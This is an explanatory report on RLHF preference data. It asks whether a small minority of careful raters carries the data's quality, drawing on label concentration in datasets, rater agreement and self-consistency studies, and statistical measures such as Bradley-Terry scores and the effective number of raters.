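# Whether a small minority of careful raters carries the quality of preference data

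## How preference data is made and what it would mean for a few raters to carry it

Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt people think is better. Companies that build chat models pay raters for these judgments and also collect them from users. Developers train models on them, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Public leaderboards use the same kind of judgment to rank finished models.

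Preference data relies on human judgment because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert adds a practical reason: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But some raters check the facts in both answers, while others skim. If few raters are careful, the quality of the whole dataset might depend on them, though "depend on" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

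### From one prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer, so it would be the same whether the rater knew that Zuma left office in 2018 or simply liked the longer reply.

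The standard method for training a chat model on such pairs dates from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. In the last step, the chat model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the chat model to raise its scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. The reward model stands in for the raters in this step and scores answers they never saw, so their habits and mistakes can spread well beyond the pairs they labelled.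 A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs.

For InstructGPT, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting. Ouyang and colleagues found these pairs so strongly correlated that they kept each ranking together in training and averaged over its pairs. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit cost. Without a second label, nobody can tell from the data whether the first rater was paying attention.

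It is hard to know how closely today's leading models follow this recipe. Lambert reports that no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He also reports that the balance between human and AI-generated labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write a for the score of answer A and b for the score of answer B. The model then gives

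P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every score does not change these chances because the differences stay the same.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. It maximises a sum in which each pair contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its label, regardless of who labelled it. Liu and colleagues state that this assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that when five people label a pair, a 3–2 vote therefore usually counts as much in training as a 5–0 vote. Some variants include a reliability parameter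 for each rater, but the standard form does not.

Labels with equal weight in the sum can move the scores by different amounts. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. A label for A then moves the scores in proportion to 0.12, the probability the model gives B, while a label for B moves them in proportion to 0.88, the probability it gives A. So if A is the better answer, a careless label for B on this easy pair moves the scores more than seven times as much as a careful label for A.

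### The same labels on a leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, the visitor votes, and then the names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count, and visitors may vote as often as they like. The ranking again comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each chat model instead of each answer. To handle ties, Arena counts a win as two matches with the same result, and a tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*).

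The basic example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking code, also omits the voter. It loads three columns, which hold the two models' names and the winner. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy page, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. It describes a reweighting that offsets how often the site samples each model, but no such correction for people who vote more than others. However, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has since September 2025 removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which amounts to a crude rater weight of one or zero.

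Since July 2026, Arena has combined the two uses of labels. It trains a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes, then uses that model to compare newly released chat models and rank them provisionally in under an hour. Past votes therefore affect the rankings of models the voters have never tried. In Arena's own test on models released after April 2026, the correlation between the provisional ranking and the ranking from live votes exceeded 0.98.

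### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

Rater accuracy is the probability that a rater's label matches the correct one. In the South African president example, the correct label is clear because one answer contains a factual error. It is less clear for other pairs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM participant who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A reader can see that reply as balanced or evasive, so it is hard to call either score a mistake. Arena treats preference and correctness as separate targets. According to its *Product Changelog*, it launched a ranking by factual accuracy in July 2026 alongside its ranking by votes.

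Researchers can still assume that every pair has a hidden true preference and estimate raters' accuracy against it, as Huang, Zong and colleagues do. They describe the assumption as a statistical device that need not imply one objectively correct answer. But "accuracy" then measures closeness to a pooled opinion, so a thoughtful rater with unusual tastes can appear careless.

Agreement is how often two raters give the same label to the same pair. Measuring it requires overlap, meaning pairs that more than one person has labelled, but no correct answer. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If a correct answer does exist and raters err independently, two raters with accuracy p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. But average agreement is also 73% in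 a large pool where half the raters never err and the other half are right 68% of the time. Finding out whether a minority of raters produces most of the good labels therefore requires figures for individual raters.

Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same judgment when shown the same or an equivalent item again. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one participant rated an identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Scores this inconsistent are a poor measure of the answer's quality. But a self-consistent rater can still be wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, and so is someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the instructions meant something else.

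### Three claims about a few raters

A small invented dataset shows the different things "a few raters carry it" can mean. Ten raters compare answers from two chat models, X and Y. Each rater labels 100 pairs, no two raters see the same pair, and X's answer is actually better in 80% of the pairs. Two careful raters are right 95% of the time, while the other eight hurry and are right 60% of the time.

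Label share is the fraction of the labels that a group supplied. The two careful raters have a label share of 20%, as one would expect of two people in ten.

A group's information share is the fraction of the usable evidence that it supplies. A simple measure of a label's value is (2p − 1)², where p is the rater's probability of being right. This is 0 for a rater who guesses at random and 1 for a rater who is always right. A careful label then counts for 0.81 and a hurried one for 0.04. The 200 careful labels add up to 162 units and the 800 hurried ones to 32, so the careful raters, who are two in ten, supply 84% of the information.

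Result dependence is how much removing the group's labels changes the outcome. With all labels included, X wins about 602 of the 1,000 comparisons. Without the careful pair, X wins about 448 of 800, or 56%. X still leads, but the gap in Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, which would badly mislead someone who wants to know how much better X is.

With a different workload, two of the hurried raters label 350 pairs each, the other six label 100 pairs between them, and the two careful raters still label 100 each. The two busiest raters have a label share of 70% and an information share of 14%. Without them, X wins about 210 of the remaining 300 comparisons, a clearer lead than before.

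In the last variation, the models are almost equal, and the raters are equally accurate and give 100 labels each. X wins by 503 votes to 497. One rater happened to vote for X 54 times and for Y 46 times. Without that rater's labels, Y leads by 451 to 449. The rater was no more careful than the others, and removing any one of several other raters may also reverse the ranking.

| Group whose labels are removed | Label share | Information share | Does the leading model change? |
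|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters, equal workloads | 20% | 84% | No |
| Two busy, hurried raters | 70% | 14% | No |
| One of ten equal raters, close race | 10% | 10% | Yes |

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Records of who labelled what establish only label share. Establishing information share also requires an estimate of each rater's accuracy, from overlap or from gold questions (items with a known answer, mixed into the work). Repeated items help too, mainly by exposing raters whose answers are close to random. To show result dependence, someone has to remove labels and then retrain the model or recompute the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues report that dropping 0.003% of the votes can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This shows that a ranking depends on very few votes, but not whether careful people cast them.

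### What hangs on the answer

The question matters most immediately for hiring. In the first version of the invented dataset, one careful label is worth about twenty hurried ones, so a developer who could identify the two careful raters could pay them several times the usual rate per label and still save money. Including the hurried labels at equal weight even weakens the evidence. X's lead is about 6.5 standard errors from a tie on all 1,000 labels, and about 7.6 on the careful 200 alone. The savings could matter, since Lambert puts a smaller data contract at roughly $500,000. But if accuracy varies little between raters, searching for exceptional ones is wasted effort, and the money is better spent on more labels.

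Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of raters small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who work full-time. Having a second rater judge every pair would expose careless work, but on a fixed budget it would halve the number of pairs.

A developer who relies on a few raters also decides whose judgment the model learns. OpenAI selected its contractors partly on how well they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task, so being a good rater already meant, to some degree, seeing things as the researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who followed instructions written by OpenAI. The narrowness of the group hardly matters for factual errors, because accurate raters will mark the same answers as wrong however many of them there are,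 but it matters a great deal for questions of opinion, such as how to judge the reply about Kanye. Human labels may be shifting towards questions of opinion, because automatic checkers can now supply the reward in mathematics and coding, as Liu and colleagues note, while helpfulness, tone and style still need a person's judgment.

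## Records of who did the labelling

Label share is the easiest of the three quantities to measure because it requires only a list of who supplied each label. Few developers publish such a list or even a summary, and the best-known figures from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2021 and 2022.

### Concentration in the early datasets

*WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, 10 through the freelancing site Upwork and 46 through the labelling company Surge AI. The five busiest supplied around half of the data. That data includes example answers as well as comparisons between answers, so their share of the comparisons alone may be somewhat different.

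Anthropic's first large preference dataset was even more concentrated. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one if the task was to provoke bad behaviour. When the researchers vetted their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, they found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

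This 80% figure describes the project at the time of vetting. The pool of workers changed afterwards, so those 20 people did not necessarily supply 80% of the labels in the final set of some 160,000 comparisons. The figure is easy to confuse with another 80% in the same paper, the share of the datasets that came from all MTurk workers, with Upwork freelancers supplying the rest. The workers also wrote the prompts, so the busiest ones had a large influence on both what people asked the model and which replies were preferred.

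*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of Anthropic's red teaming. In each attack, a worker tried to get a model to say something harmful and chose the more harmful of two replies after every turn. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model. Of the 324 workers, about 50 produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The public data identifies each worker by an anonymous number, so anyone can repeat the count.

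Work was also unevenly spread among the volunteers in OpenAssistant, an open project in which more than 13,000 people wrote, rated and ranked chat messages. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, fewer than 50 each on average, but Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a few "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. They warn that it probably over-represents those users' values and interests. The project merged several people's rankings of the same replies, so no one person could settle a ranking alone, but people who ranked often still influenced more of the rankings.

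InstructGPT's labels would have come from few people even if its 40 or so screened contractors had all done equal amounts.

### The effective number of raters

These figures are hard to compare because each paper cuts the distribution at a different point. One common way to put them on a single scale is the effective number of raters. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the label shares of the individual raters, as fractions that add up to 1. Then

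effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If n raters do equal amounts of work, the result is n. If one person does everything, it is 1.

Suppose 20 people produce 80% of the labels in equal shares, and another 280 people split the rest equally. Each of the 20 has a share of 0.04, and their squared shares add up to 0.032. Each of the 280 has a share of about 0.0007, and their squared shares add up to about 0.00014. The total is about 0.03214, and one divided by that is about 31, so the labelling is as concentrated as if 31 people had done equal amounts.

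The formula matters most for habits that a rater brings to every pair. Suppose each rater has a personal lean, such as a fondness for long answers, and these leans vary independently from person to person. Averaging over the whole dataset cancels much of this variation, and the remainder shrinks with the square root of the effective number of raters. With 31 effective raters, the remaining lean is typically about 18% as large as one person's. If all 300 had done equal amounts, it would be about 6%. Random errors cancel according to the number of labels, whoever made them, so a very large dataset can average away nearly all its random errors and still reflect the tastes of a few people.

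When a paper reports only how many people supplied a given percentage of the data, the formula gives an upper limit, because uneven work within that busy group would lower the result. The limit is about 18 for WebGPT and 77 for the red-teaming data. For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data at the time of vetting, it is 31, regardless of the number of other workers.

Busy raters may not have changed a particular result even when the effective number is low. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this in their study of how far raters contradict themselves. They computed the average gap between a rater's scores twice, first weighting every pair of scores equally and then weighting every rater equally, so that prolific raters could not dominate. The two averages differed by less than one point in each category. Anyone whose data identifies the raters can easily run the same check.

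### How Anthropic chose its regular workers

The 20 people behind the 80% figure had already done most of the work when Anthropic's researchers looked at them. The researchers then judged their conversations, mainly on how sophisticated and varied these were. Anthropic did not pick these people for careful labelling, so the figure does not support the idea of a careful minority. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its replies, and spot-checking their writing was simpler than checking their labels.

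Workers who passed Anthropic's light vetting joined a "select" list. Together with similarly vetted freelancers from Upwork, they numbered about 30. This group regularly received high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers daily on Slack. Anthropic also banned a small number of people for very poor work. It did not evaluate its occasional workers the way it evaluated the prolific ones, so the selection cannot show which group labelled better.

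The paper's one result that bears on the conjecture is discouraging. The researchers had workers review one another's conversations, and considered using each worker's performance as a reviewer to estimate their quality as an author. If good writers were reliably good judges, the reviewing scores should have matched the researchers' own spot-checks of authors, but they matched poorly. This is a weak test, because the reviewing scores were noisy. For instance, workers who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement from reviewers, since the choice between replies was harder too.

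There is also direct evidence that careful checking would have changed some labels. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. In a later comparison of about 320 examples, workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The data was still good enough to train much better models, and the researchers note that they achieved this without sophisticated quality controls. Because nobody had established which workers were careful, it is hard to credit a careful minority with that success.

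### Prolific raters and careful raters

A person can supply many labels by working long hours or by working fast, and piece rates reward both. Anthropic paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five red-teaming conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which paid $15 to $19. Someone who rushed through six sets in an hour would have earned $45 to $57, while freelancers on Upwork were paid $20 an hour however fast they worked.

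Ganguli and colleagues describe some workers who reused a template, asking for an insulting term for a group and changing only the group and the letter the term had to start with. This produces attacks quickly, with little thought about whether they are useful. Each one adds to the worker's share of the data, though a model learns much less from the fiftieth variation than from the first. According to the dataset's documentation, many of these attacks are redundant.

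How workers were paid also seems to have affected output within Anthropic's select group. About half its members came from MTurk and half from Upwork, but the MTurk half usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, roughly four to six times as much per person. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to MTurk workers choosing to take on more work and to payment by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations. The researchers also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms that pay by the hour.

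Prolific raters are not necessarily careless. WebGPT's contractors were paid by the hour, after a trial in which OpenAI checked their work by hand. They spent about ten minutes on the average comparison, yet five of them did half the work. OpenAssistant's power users earned only leaderboard points, many of which depended on how other users judged their contributions. Heavy contributors thus appear under piece rates, hourly pay and no pay, so a rater's high output is little evidence of how they worked.

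Speed is also an ambiguous sign. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, treats a short response time as a sign that the rater had a strong preference, so a quick choice may mean that one answer was plainly better. People also work at different speeds, so the paper's method can compare times within one rater's work instead of across raters.

Ganguli and colleagues come closest to measuring whether individual workers differed in quality. They fitted a statistical model to estimate each worker's effectiveness, meaning how harmful the language model's worst reply tended to be when that person attacked it, and found that some workers were much more effective than others. But a worker could be good at provoking harmful replies and still choose carelessly between the two replies on the screen. The measure is also partly circular, because the harm scores come from a reward model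 that Anthropic trained on choices by the same pool of workers. An attack therefore scores as effective partly because the replies it provokes resemble those the pool had marked as harmful.

The researchers then asked whether prolific or unusually effective workers had distorted their main findings, such as the finding that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. They repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each worker, adjusting for the platform and for how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and the main findings held. This is reassuring about the comparison between models if each worker's skill at attacking was about the same across models, as a single baseline per worker assumes. The analysis does not show how the reward model would have changed without the 50 busiest people, because nobody removed their labels and retrained it.

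### What developers have disclosed since 2025

More recent public datasets come from far larger groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries ranked replies by their own preferences. The median rater completed 26 conversations, containing 67 comparisons, and the busiest completed 249.

These figures rule out concentration like that of 2022. At least half the raters completed 26 or more conversations, so the total is at least 46,852 conversations, and the busiest rater supplied at most 0.53% of them. The effective number of raters is therefore at least 188, and probably much higher.

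For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an even larger pool of over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared answers, with three to five people judging each pair. The paper breaks down the raters by country but doesn't report how much each person did. For the 40,476 pairs in the release, the average is about 19 to 32 labels per person. However, the average doesn't show how evenly the work was divided, and OpenAssistant's average was also modest.

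| Source | Raters | Disclosed shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | 56 | 5 people supplied about 50% | At most about 18 |
| Bai and colleagues | Changed over time | About 20 people supplied about 80% at vetting | At most about 31 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | About 50 people supplied about 80% | At most about 77 |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 | Median of 26 conversations, maximum of 249 | At least 188 |
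| Wang and colleagues | Over 6,400 | By country only | Unknown |

NVIDIA's data also shows why a count of individual raters can mislead. Scale AI managed the raters for about 80% of the pairs, and another company, Translated, managed those for the rest, which were multilingual. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer better outright, while Translated's more often called one slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, though easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference. If training is the reason, thousands of raters share a habit that came from one company, and the effective number overstates their independence.

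Filtering can also change each rater's share of the labels. For each pair, NVIDIA kept only the three labels that agreed most closely, and it dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. As a result, a rater who often disagreed with the others has a smaller share of the released labels than of the labels collected. According to Lambert, commercial buyers also expect to throw out some data, more of it from a vendor's early batches than from later ones. The vendor's record of who did the work may therefore not match what the developer trains on.

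Developers increasingly want specialists for this work. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for its science and mathematics questions and software engineering experience for its coding questions. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors. Fewer people qualify for such work, so it could again become concentrated among a few raters, but a dataset's total number of raters would not show this.

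Little information is available about who labelled the data for the leading commercial models. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies and found all of them opaque about data labour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers select raters and combine their judgments. Lambert says that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that its collection is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. One obstacle to openness is that vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to release the data they buy.

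Even a complete list of raters would not show who chose each label, because a rater can now ask a chatbot which answer is better. NVIDIA let its raters use web search but prohibited AI tools, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Kilcher and colleagues warned in 2023 that some OpenAssistant users might have automated their contributions. If 300 people do equal amounts of work and 100 of them pass every pair to the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict on a given pair, the chatbot supplies a third of the labels. The effective number of raters then falls from 300 to about 9, although the records still list 300 people.

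## What agreement and self-consistency studies show

Records of who labelled the data don't show how good anyone's labels were. Agreement rates, which many projects publish, give a better idea. When raters choose between two AI answers, average agreement is mostly between 58% and 77%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

### Agreement rates since 2020

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI hired raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and its researchers judged some of the same pairs. Raters and researchers chose the same summary about 73% of the time, excluding pairs that either side found equally good. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time.

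The 73% is an average. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same model, while the easiest compared a weaker model's summary with one written by the Reddit poster. Difficulty alone can account for about 15 points of this 20-point range, because the researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% to about 80% on the same two kinds of pair. That leaves little for differences in skill to explain. OpenAI also fired its lowest-performing raters, which would have narrowed the differences among those who stayed.

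In InstructGPT, screening did not raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that the screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group, whom OpenAI had not screened and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may not have judged equally hard pairs, so the gap doesn't show that screening lowered agreement. But the figures don't support the idea that the screening test picked out unusually careful people.

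Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic agreed only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This can happen because a model learns from thousands of labels, so one-off mistakes partly cancel out.

Agreement rates have hardly risen since, even among experts who take their time. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real jobs, people from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three of 16 experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with higher agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. People who spend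 an hour on a comparison are not skimming, so a rate near 70% is compatible with careful raters who see things differently. Agreement is lower on personal matters. For *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters compared replies in emotional conversations and agreed on 57.6% of choices.

Some published figures look much worse or much better than these because of how researchers handle ties and outliers. In the public dataset MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. Raters could also call a tie, and did so in about 26% of their verdicts, according to *ResponseRank*. Two people choosing at random among three options would agree only a third of the time, so the experts agreed more often than chance would predict.

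At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data and 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than guessing and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The weighted form penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For HelpSteer2, however, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a weighted kappa of only 0.389. The gap is most likely there because NVIDIA filtered out outlying labels and disputed pairs. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels would turn guessing into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-point scale, but it still raises measured agreement.

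### From agreement to accuracy

As the opening section showed, 73% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 84% if every pair has a correct answer and equally accurate raters err independently. When accuracies differ, the same calculation gives their mean, provided that all pairs are equally hard. Two raters with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two random raters from a large pool with mean accuracy m, pq averages m², however widely the accuracies vary. This gives

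average agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

The formula depends only on mean accuracy, so pools with very different distributions of accuracy can have the same average rate, as these three do. The last column uses the measure of information from the opening section, (2p − 1)² per label, and assumes equal workloads.

| Pool of raters | Average agreement | Individual raters' agreement with the rest | Information share of the best fifth |
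|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is 84% accurate | 73% | 73% | 20% |
| A fifth are perfect, the rest 80% accurate | 73% | 84% or 70% | 41% |
| 68% are perfect, 32% guess | 73% | 84% or 50% | 29% |

Average accuracy still limits how much of the information a careful minority can supply. Even if the best fifth never err, the other raters must average 80% accuracy to bring the mean to 84%. Under these assumptions, the best fifth supply at most 41% of the information, compared with 84% in the earlier example of ten raters. For a careful fifth to supply 84% in a large pool, average agreement would have to be about 57% or lower, well below most of the published rates.

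Individual agreement rates do separate the three pools. A rater with accuracy p agrees with randomly chosen colleagues, whose average accuracy is m, at the rate pm + (1 − p)(1 − m). If m is 84%, the rate is 84% for a perfect rater, 70% for one who is 80% accurate and 50% for one who guesses. With 20 shared pairs, a rater's measured rate has a standard error of about ten points, which is too large to tell 84% from 70% reliably. With 100 shared pairs, the error falls to about four points.

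A result from Stiennon and colleagues allows a rough check on the assumption that raters err independently. Single labels agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If raters and researchers were all about 83% accurate and erred independently, the majority verdict would have agreed about 78% of the time. If the disagreement came entirely from pairs on which everyone guesses, voting would have changed nothing. Much of the disagreement therefore behaved like independent error. However, this check can't be used to distinguish the three pools, because three raters drawn at random produce a correct majority equally often in each.

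### Shared biases and uneven difficulty

When most raters share a bias, measures of agreement can rank the careful raters lowest. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs one answer is fluent but false, and only a tenth of raters check the facts. Everyone else prefers the false answer, and all raters judge the remaining pairs correctly. Raters who don't check would then agree with the whole group 98% of the time, and those who do check only 82% of the time. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, whose workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

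Uneven difficulty can hide a careful minority in another way. Suppose 40% of pairs are obvious to everyone. On the other 60%, a fifth of the raters are always right and the rest are right 57% of the time. Average agreement is again 73%. The careful fifth agree with other raters 79% of the time and the rest 71%. That difference looks modest, but the careful fifth supply about 93% of the information on the pairs that are not obvious. The 41% limit no longer holds, because the obvious pairs raise everyone's agreement without showing who is careful.

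Difficulty varies in real data. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and their scores varied most for prompts of medium to high harm. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, expert and crowd verdicts differed about as often on pairs from closely matched models (48%) as on pairs from models far apart in quality (51%), so difficulty does not depend only on the quality gap between models.

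Differences in taste are a further problem, because they leave no single correct answer. In *AttuneBench*, one rater agreed with each of the other two on more than 61% of choices, but those two agreed with each other on only 49.1%. If the same answers were correct for all three raters and each chose them with better-than-chance accuracy, every pair should agree more than half the time. With only three raters, this result could be due to chance, but if it isn't, ranking them by accuracy makes little sense.

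Jha looked for a comparable split between groups. On 2,885 MultiPref pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Independent mistakes could produce most or all of these disagreements. Ignoring ties, if all four raters were 84% accurate, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 7% of such pairs, and at 82% accuracy on about 9%. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, and it does not show which group was right.

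### Individual raters' results

Few projects publish results for individual raters. The broadest evidence concerns the 227 people who labelled MultiPref. *RE-PO* (2025) presents a method that estimates each rater's reliability while training the model. For MultiPref, it finds a reliable majority and a sizeable tail of raters whose labels it gives less weight. This looks more like a pool in which most raters are good and some guess than one that depends on a few careful people. But the method estimates reliability from the raters' own labels, without an outside standard of correctness, so the tail may include careful people with unusual tastes.

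A smaller set of results comes from aesthetic judgments. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the rankings implied by each rater's pairwise choices had correlations of 0.777 to 0.923 with the group's consensus, so no rater was far from the group. The paper also illustrates why scoring style is a poor guide to how careful a rater is. When raters gave scores from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs, one used the two extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81% of the time, yet their rankings could still be similar.

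### How often raters contradict themselves

Two raters may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them has no settled view. Asking the same rater the same question twice helps to tell these apart.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" apparently counted as a change. Two people with identical tastes who waver this much would also agree with each other only 68% of the time, so agreement around 70% doesn't necessarily mean that people want different things.

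People also contradict themselves within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk with four models, score each conversation and rank the models. The highest-scoring model also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether raters remember their choices. Fifty people compared AI answers, and four times per person the researchers secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps. The 11 who noticed at least one were not necessarily more careful than the rest, because if everyone had the same 6% chance of noticing any given swap, about 11 people in 50 would notice at least one.

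Raters can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Similarity is easier to define than quality, so inconsistency elsewhere may be due as much to the question as to the raters.

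### Is the typical rater inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that self-contradiction is typical of raters, not a fault of a few bad ones. In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they looked for similar prompts scored by the same person, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but the median rater's own inconsistency rate was 56%.

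The gap between the pooled rate of 20% and the median rater's 56% could arise if raters with many repeated items were more consistent, because a pooled rate gives them more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues do not break down their results by number of repeats, but an appendix suggests another explanation. There, they repeat the PRISM count at the same similarity threshold and find 43,933 pairs instead of 683. Of the larger set, 54.9% are inconsistent, which is close to the median rater's 56%. The 20% and the 56% therefore probably describe different sets of pairs, so the gap is no evidence that raters with many repeats are more consistent.

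The larger set is also a poor test of consistency. PRISM's participants scored up to four models' answers to their opening prompt and two answers to each later one. They seldom sent the same prompt twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists 26,673 distinct prompts across 8,011 conversations, which averaged 3.4 turns each, or about 27,200 turns in total. Most of the 43,933 pairs are therefore almost certainly different answers to a single prompt. A consistent rater should score a good answer and a bad one differently, for example at 90 and 30. If this reading is right, the 56% figure is weak evidence about whether the typical rater is consistent.

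Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and in only 44 of those did the answers also come from the same model. Scores in those 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many exact repeats received consistent scores, so the PRISM examples do not establish how often raters contradict themselves. Some of the differences may also come from context, since participants scored answers side by side and a mediocre answer looks better next to a bad one.

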